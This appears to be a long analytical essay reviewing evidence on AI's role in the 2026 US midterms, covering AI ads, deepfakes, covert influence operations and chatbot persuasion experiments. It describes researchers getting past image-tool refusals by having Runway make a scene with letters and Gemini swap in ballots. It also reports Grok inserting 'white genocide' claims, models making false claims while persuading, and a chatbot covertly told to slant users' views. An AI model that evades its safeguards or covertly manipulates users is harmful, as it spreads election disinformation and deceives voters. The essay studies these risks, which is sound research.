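The comparison with 2024 makes the change look bigger than it was. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, and AI makes only production cheaper. Without AI, campaigns would probably have spent much of that money showing conventional advertisements. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), total advertising spending in the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, so known AI advertisements made up less than 3% of it. The true share is higher. The project's co-director, Michael Franz, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI, because many states and the federal government don't require labels.

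Some of these advertisements were plain caricature, such as one in Maine that showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash. Others were realistic. PolitiFact examined a series by the group Citizens for Sanity that attacked James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, with footage showing him saying ridiculous things at events that never happened. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI.

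Spending totals cannot show whether viewers thought the Talarico footage was real. A viewer who did would have a false belief about what he said, even if it did not change her vote. Studies of advertising measure votes and opinions of candidates, so they would miss that harm.

### Fake images on request

Ordinary users can make such pictures too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular AI tools that researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran between February and August 2026. Their requests were based on common election conspiracy theories. All six chatbots refused to endorse the false claims in text, although they made some factual slips. But every tool asked for images, video or audio produced convincing fakes. These included one of a person stuffing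 a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, and a government memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters.

Some of the refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image tool, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then gave that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, which it did. When they repeated the image requests in October, Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark, and Meta's AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now responded to such requests with cartoons.

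The Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier report, *Fake Image Factories* (2024), tested leading image generators with 40 prompts and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That figure is a share of attempts, whereas the Brennan Center found that every tool's safeguards failed at least once. Neither result measures how many voters saw such pictures. Together they show that companies' safeguards were not what kept fakes rare in 2024, and that anyone who wanted a fake ballot-stuffing photograph in October 2026 could have one.

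### How far influence operations have travelled

Foreign governments have more money and patience than pranksters, so their operations are a harder test of the sceptics' case. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reported since 2024 on groups that used ChatGPT for covert campaigns. Its investigators rate each campaign from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined the company.

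| Category | What has happened | Example that OpenAI rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | Chinese accounts attacking American data centres, 2026 |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms or reaches several communities, but not both | Iranian batches of social media comments, 2026 |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Russian operation "Stop News", 2024 |
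| 4 | News media outside social networks pick it up | Iranian articles under false names, 2026 |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it | The Russian operation "Dark Clark", 2026 |
| 6 | It brings about a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from May 2024, rated above Category 2, and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave operators more volume and better translation but did not solve their main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. Stop News had this problem when OpenAI (2025) looked at it again. Its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of that account's posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged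 about 5,100 views each, with no sign that anyone had shared them. A Chinese operation against American data centres did worse still. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and code for automating logins, and PC Gamer quotes the company's rating of Category One with no evidence of breakout.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got much further. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists with Western identities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets published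 or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, including the Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before they appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the network posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

Ahmed calls the articles fabricated news stories, but the clearest deception was in the bylines. That is enough to do harm, because a reader who would discount an article by a hired propagandist has no reason to discount one by a freelance reporter. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Better writing can therefore get a false author into an established outlet, though so far only into minor ones, and the sceptics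 were too quick to say that better quality would go unseen because most people stick to such outlets.

The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had rated 5, but AI had less to do with its success. The operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these recruits appear to have written much of the think tank's published material. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report they claimed to have sent Lima's schools an email, supposedly from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Forging such an email does not require AI.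 Peruvian and Polish newspapers ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI also warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations, and it finds that those that get their content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This supports the sceptics' view that distribution is the bottleneck, but it also shows a way around it. The scale measures how far content travels, not whether it changes readers' opinions, and nobody has measured how many readers the Iranian articles persuaded.

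The record is also incomplete. OpenAI can examine only accounts on its own service, and an operator who instead downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, leaves no trace with any AI company. Careless operators are easier to catch, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Tadepalli doubts that anyone has ever changed their mind because of a no-name account on X, but a person persuaded by a covert campaign would not know that it was one. There could be many undetected operations, and a few could matter in a particular town or a close vote. A huge one is unlikely to go unnoticed, because a campaign that changed a country's opinion by ten points would have to show its content to millions of people, and pollsters would notice the shift even if they misjudged the cause.

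### What a polling miss can reveal

Republicans bought most of the AI advertising in the midterms. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) puts Republican-affiliated sponsors at 88% of the spending in the October count, and Tadepalli puts them at about 90% of the final total. (Deck gives 90% as the share of advertisements, not spending.) Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained late in the campaign and beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also reports that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective.

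The polling argument fails because the effect of AI advertisements would be too small to detect in a polling miss. If advertising moved the average race by three points in all, which is generous given the experiments on campaign contact, and AI advertisements had 3% of that effect because they had about 3% of the money, they would have contributed 0.09 points. If they were five times as persuasive per dollar as ordinary advertisements, they would have contributed 0.45 points. Republicans would then have missed their polls by about 4.45 points without the AI advertisements and by 4 points with them. The observed 4-point miss is therefore consistent both with that effect and with no effect at all.

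Polls miss for many other reasons, such as supporters of one party being less willing to answer or pollsters misjudging who will vote. If misses in individual races typically vary by about four points, an analyst would need around 400 independent races to detect an average effect of 0.4 points. With that many races, the uncertainty in the average is 0.2 points (4 divided by the square root of 400), and an effect has to be about twice the uncertainty to stand out. No midterm has 400 well-polled races, and the misses in one year tend to lean the same way, so they are far from independent.

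The timing is also a problem, because many of the advertisements had been running for months and the people pollsters interviewed in October had already seen them. Any effect on those people was already in the polls, so only changes after the last interviews, or changes in who turned out, could appear as a polling miss. Republicans might also have done even worse without the advertisements.

The election result counts against the most dramatic predictions. If AI advertisements had swung voters by ten points in the final days, something else would have had to push them fourteen points the other way, which is hard to believe. But we can't tell from the result whether the advertisements had no effect or worked slightly better than a leaflet, and previous research gives little reason to expect a larger effect than that from any kind of advertisement.

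### Doubting what is true

Rejecting true information can also harm people. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants reports of real political scandals, in text or on video, and invented the politicians' responses. In some versions the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by suggesting that nobody can know what is true any more or by urging supporters to rally against lying opponents. In others the politician apologised or said nothing.

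Dismissing a report as misinformation raised support for a politician among people of different parties, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. It did not lower participants' trust in the media in general.

The gain across party lines weakens the sceptics' claim that the tactic depends mainly on partisanship. The video result matters more, because it comes from a time when people had good reason to think that video was hard to fake. *Misinformation reloaded?* cited this research in 2023, and voters have since seen lifelike footage of Talarico saying things he never said. A politician caught on camera can now point to such footage to cast doubt on a real recording, and it is unclear whether video still counters false denials as well as it did. Checking has become harder too. When the Brennan Center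 researchers gave the fake pictures back to the chatbots and asked if they were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, so chatbots will probably be little help to someone trying to prove that a recording is genuine.

Simon thinks the loss of trust is a bigger danger than changed votes. In many countries people already have little trust in governments and the news media, and most expect AI to make those institutions worse. If a newspaper fills its pages with careless AI text, or people believe that politicians are using AI to rig elections, trust may fall further even if the rigging barely happens. Trust could fall this way even if AI persuades nobody. But Simon does not measure how much AI has reduced trust so far, and he regards elected leaders who ignore the rule of law as a much larger threat to democracy.

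American elections show how much distrust can grow without AI. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says that election security has improved vastly over the past couple of decades. In the same years, elections became a subject of conspiracy theories, and the president and his administration now repeat many of the falsehoods. The administration has also cut programmes that helped local officials protect elections and spread accurate information about them.

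Warnings about AI may themselves add to the distrust. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* that people who keep hearing that AI can decide elections may doubt results that AI had nothing to do with, especially close ones. People also tend to think that others are easier to fool than they are, so a voter who trusts her own judgement may still conclude that a deepfake swayed her neighbours. Simon and Altay cite a survey from the 2024 campaign in which four out of five Americans expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though this is only a correlation, and worried people may simply follow more of that news. The day before the midterms, Xinhua told its readers that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds" in the United States. Most of its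 article consisted of real figures and quotations from American experts, so a foreign state that wants to make an election look corrupt needs to invent very little.

Simon and Altay concede that overreacting to AI may do less harm than underreacting. The wording of warnings probably matters. Ahmed advises voters to be sceptical of any photo or clip about voting that lacks a clear source, and to get information about how to vote from their local election office. On its own, the first piece of advice could do more harm than good, because most of what people see is true and general suspicion makes them reject it. The second lets voters settle their doubts, but only if they still trust the election office, and Norden says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections.

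## How strongly AI changes minds in an assigned conversation

Unlike a fake photograph, a chatbot can tailor its case to each person and respond to their doubts. Since 2024, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss a political question, a conspiracy theory or a charity with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. These survey experiments are the main reason to think that AI is unusually persuasive.

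### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers recruit paid survey-takers from an online panel such as Prolific. Each person rates how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. In the treatment group, a chatbot argues for one side over several rounds of text messages, typically for 7 to 14 minutes. In the control group, a chatbot talks about something unrelated, such as recycling. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later.

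The control group is there because people's answers drift even without persuasion. Someone who first answers 5 has more room to go up than down, so their second answer will tend to be higher even without a conversation. Suppose the treatment group's average rises from 40 to 53 and the control group's rises from 40 to 42. The drift is 2 points, so the effect of the conversation is 11 points.

A well-known early example is Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo respond to the evidence each person gave for their belief. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. Psychologists had argued that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. The result suggests that earlier corrections failed partly because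 they didn't address people's particular reasons for believing.

This improved what people believed, but later experiments found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that a model was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers in a quiz.

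### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the method to elections in a December 2025 *Nature* study. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 American citizens gave their views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia summary. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

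David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved opinion by about 1.25 points on a 0–100 scale, so a conversation moved it roughly two to three times as much. But a conversation takes much more of a voter's time than an advertisement, so the comparison favors the chatbot.

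The largest shift came among about 500 Americans who talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled, human campaigners also did better on ballot measures than in contests between parties, so party loyalty seems to limit AI persuasion as it limits canvassing.

### Many facts, delivered fast

The largest study of what makes AI persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Kobi Hackenburg works at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In three experiments, 76,977 participants in Britain each talked with one of 19 AI models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. An average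 conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, compared with about 6 or 7 points for a static 200-word message from the same models.

Smaller studies had missed that advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

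The two studies agree that tailoring arguments to the person adds little. The British team tried telling the model the person's opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with personal details, and using those details to choose its replies. Together these added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. This contradicts the common fear that AI will find each person's weak spot. The best-known evidence for that fear is a debate experiment with 820 people. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, summarise its result as an 81.7% increase in the odds of opinion change when GPT-4 had basic personal details. But that figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents, so it combines the effect of having the details with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person.

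Model size mattered more, though its effect was not very large. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

The team also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with an OpenAI model thought to be vastly larger. Someone can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's best system or its permission.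 The same method added only about 0.6 points to the big commercial models.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experience and listens without judging. Telling the model to supply many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more claims.

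The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they compared with those of professionals, and rated 81% of the claims accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

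False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, probably because a model that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares runs out of accurate ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because a campaign has no reason to lie but also no reason to correct its chatbot's errors. Lin and colleagues had also asked for facts, and the commentary on their study in *Nature* still warned of "uneven inaccuracies" that spread even when a model is told to be truthful.

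### Against champion debaters

Earlier studies did not show that AI was more persuasive than a skilled human, because their human persuaders were mostly other survey participants. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

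The debaters chose the ten policy issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
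| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Talking with AI shifted people's views by about 13 points. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, and its advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the subject. Of those who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans. None of the 275 human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average.

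The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

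The coached debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining advantage for AI.

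Word for word, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion, and it won by writing more. The researchers did not randomise the number of claims separately from length and speed, so something else about long, fast replies may also help. They suggest that such replies may leave people less time to think of objections. The rules also favoured the AI somewhat, because humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. The AI's lead might shrink on the telephone, because listeners cannot take in 294 words in a second, but confirming that would require a spoken experiment.

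The finding most relevant to public epistemics is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard false claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard true ones. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so persuasive AI need not be less truthful than human campaigners. But if listeners can't tell the difference, accuracy depends on the companies that build the models and the people who write their instructions.

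### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk for about seven minutes, most of them with a model that argued for one of several real petitions on subjects like facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, people had to visit a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The most effective approach, which let the model choose among several persuasion techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

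The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, but that was the smallest increase among the eight strategies.

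According to the researchers, the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition needs a reason to spend two minutes signing now, not more facts about the technology, so it helps to get her to say when and how she will sign.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with only 15 and eight data points, the true correlation could be moderately positive in both experiments. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for opinions to predict. The split between supporters and non-supporters is more convincing. An AI that mostly gets people to act on what they already believe would barely change the polls, but it could make small groups with dangerous beliefs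 more likely to act on them. Nobody has tested whether AI can do this for actions with personal stakes as high as joining a protest or refusing a vaccine.

AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, people talked either with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. This time the researchers instructed the model to explain what a donation achieves, because in the petition study that approach had been better at getting people to act than facts about the issue. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

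### Whether people discount an AI

In several experiments, people resisted AI less than they resisted a human, even though an AI instructed to argue for one side should lead people to discount its claims at least as much as they discount a car dealer's.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it, and not trying left them more open to the other side.

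Reason reports that people in the GPT-4 debate experiment moved further towards their opponent's position when they thought the opponent was an AI. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts the ego less. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to an opposing message when they believed that AI had written it, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. They are wrong about the intent when someone has told the AI to persuade.

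People become more resistant when they have a reason to suspect the AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that a government must balance its budget the way a household does. Beforehand, some read that the model's training data favoured the other party, and some of those also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The conversation reduced belief in the misconception by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, a 28% smaller effect. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one.

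The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which fits Tomaino's account, since arguing back seems to protect people from persuasion. But here the AI was right, or at least agreed with most economists, and the people who argued back ended up with less accurate beliefs. Accusations that AI is politically biased are now common in American politics, and they could weaken AI's ability to correct errors as well as its ability to mislead.

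A warning that does not mention party can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or another political topic with a model that argued for a particular side. Some first read a paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The main estimate is that this warning cut opinion change by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made people warier of this particular conversation rather than of AI in general.

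The 48% figure depends on the averaging method, which pools the percentage reductions for each topic and each style of argument. If the effects are pooled in points instead, the warning removed about 2 points, while people who read no warning moved by about 8, which suggests a reduction nearer a quarter. Both measures suggest that a simple warning helps. However, participants read it just before the conversation, and nobody has shown that it would still work after people had seen it many times. The researchers also didn't test whether it makes people resist accurate arguments.

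Warnings may also fail against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on AI systems that flatter their users and take their side in personal disputes. A label saying only that the adviser was an AI changed nothing. Labels that described the flattery changed how people saw the system but did not reliably reduce the influence of its advice. The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which a warning about accuracy doesn't change. People may therefore find it harder to guard against an assistant they have come to like than against one that opens with an argument about housing policy.

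Tom Stafford is more hopeful. In *Language models are persuasive*, he reasons that if made-up facts contaminate AI models, people will come to trust the models less. That would be source discounting over years. But people would have to find out that the facts were made up, and participants in the contest with debaters mostly did not notice, so the correction would have to come from journalists, rival companies or researchers who check the claims.

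### How far the results carry

An effect of 10 or 13 points is large by political science standards, but it is only the term A in the earlier formula, the change among people who pay attention.

The share of the change that lasts (L) was less than half in two follow-ups. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who had run the contest with experts re-surveyed 2,782 of the participants, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining 1.9 points are evidence that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But if every adult had one such conversation and nobody countered it, public opinion would differ by only about two points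 most of a year later. A campaign could avoid most of this fading by holding its conversations in the final week.

People may have hundreds of conversations with an assistant, but most of these experiments involved only one. In one of the few exceptions, by Carrillo and colleagues, 770 Italians talked with the same model about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. Their conviction in their original position stayed much the same from week to week. This is weak evidence that the effects of repeated conversations don't accumulate, because the models were not built to be as persuasive as possible and the chat interface offered people ready-made challenges to what the AI had written. The researchers also measured conviction only after each conversation, so they would have missed any change during the first one. Only a third of the people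 they invited completed all four weeks.

Earlier studies showed less of an advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 SD), though results varied widely between studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Later results supersede this average more than they contradict it, because they come from newer models in longer conversations. Still, AI is not more persuasive than humans in every setting, and its advantage is clearest in long text conversations full of claims.

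The people in these experiments had also agreed to talk and were paid for it, at about £12 an hour in the British studies. They were talking to strangers, so the AI never had to compete with a friend or family doctor they already trusted. The actions asked of them were small, such as giving a signature or part of a £1 bonus the researchers had just given them. Someone who wants to persuade the public has to get those minutes of attention without paying for them. When Velez and colleagues let the arguments come up in people's own use of a chatbot over eight weeks, opinions barely moved.

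## Whether persuasive conversations happen in ordinary life

People in a survey experiment have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, but Velez and colleagues wanted to know how an AI company could influence people who were using an assistant for something else, such as planning a trip. They had in mind Grok, the chatbot built into X, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too obvious to go unnoticed, but a more careful company might slant its answers without users realising.

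### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a chatbot built for the study. It worked much like a commercial one, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and people could import their saved preferences from their usual assistant. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it.

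They then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. For another 1,422, the researchers gave the chatbot a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

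The model's hidden instruction was to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention UBI in passing, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy topic for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects with everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also want to sway people on UBI, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

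At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI. One asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. The researchers also analysed the answers to that question as votes in an imaginary ballot, counting supporters as "yes" and everyone else as "no".

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
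| Shift on the yes/no item, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Extra feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Extra feeling that it was biased, in SD | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.069 SD. On the yes/no item, the range is −1.6 to 3.7 points, compared with 17 to 25 points for the overt conversation. The researchers also asked one of the UBI questions every week, but found no detectable shift in any of the seven weekly surveys and no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

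### Where the tenfold gap comes from

In the stealth group, 40% of people never saw a mention of UBI. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in every participant's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money and jobs to the home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. They estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly twice per person in two months.

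To work out how much this matters, the researchers used a stricter measure, the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the side it had been given. Some mentions of UBI were too hedged to count. Assignment to the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points, which is how 0.034 SD across the whole group becomes 0.068 SD among those reached. The overt conversation reached everyone assigned to it, so the gap between the two treatments splits into two parts:

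0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3 ≈ 10.6

Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two. If the hidden argument had reached every user, the effect would have been about 0.07 SD, a fifth as large as the effect of one overt conversation. The remaining factor of five comes from weaker persuasion among the people who did receive the argument. This factor is uncertain because the effect among those people could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.136 SD, and at the top of that range the factor would be under three.

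The number of words can't fully explain why the stealth conversations persuaded people less than the overt chat, although a passing remark is a weaker treatment than a debate. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, against 212 in the overt chat, but people who received the argument got it in 2.7 conversations on average, or about 150 words in all. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

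Timing probably matters too. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have read the last remark about UBI weeks before. About a quarter of respondents had talked about something that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. The effect among those reached in this group was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, forgetting explains a factor of about two, and how little the remarks contained explains the remaining factor of 2.6.

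An earlier trial on the same platform fits this reading. In the third week, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD that week, but the difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was an undetectable 0.03 SD by about nine weeks. So a concealed instruction can persuade people when they sit down to discuss the subject, but the effect fades within a couple of months.

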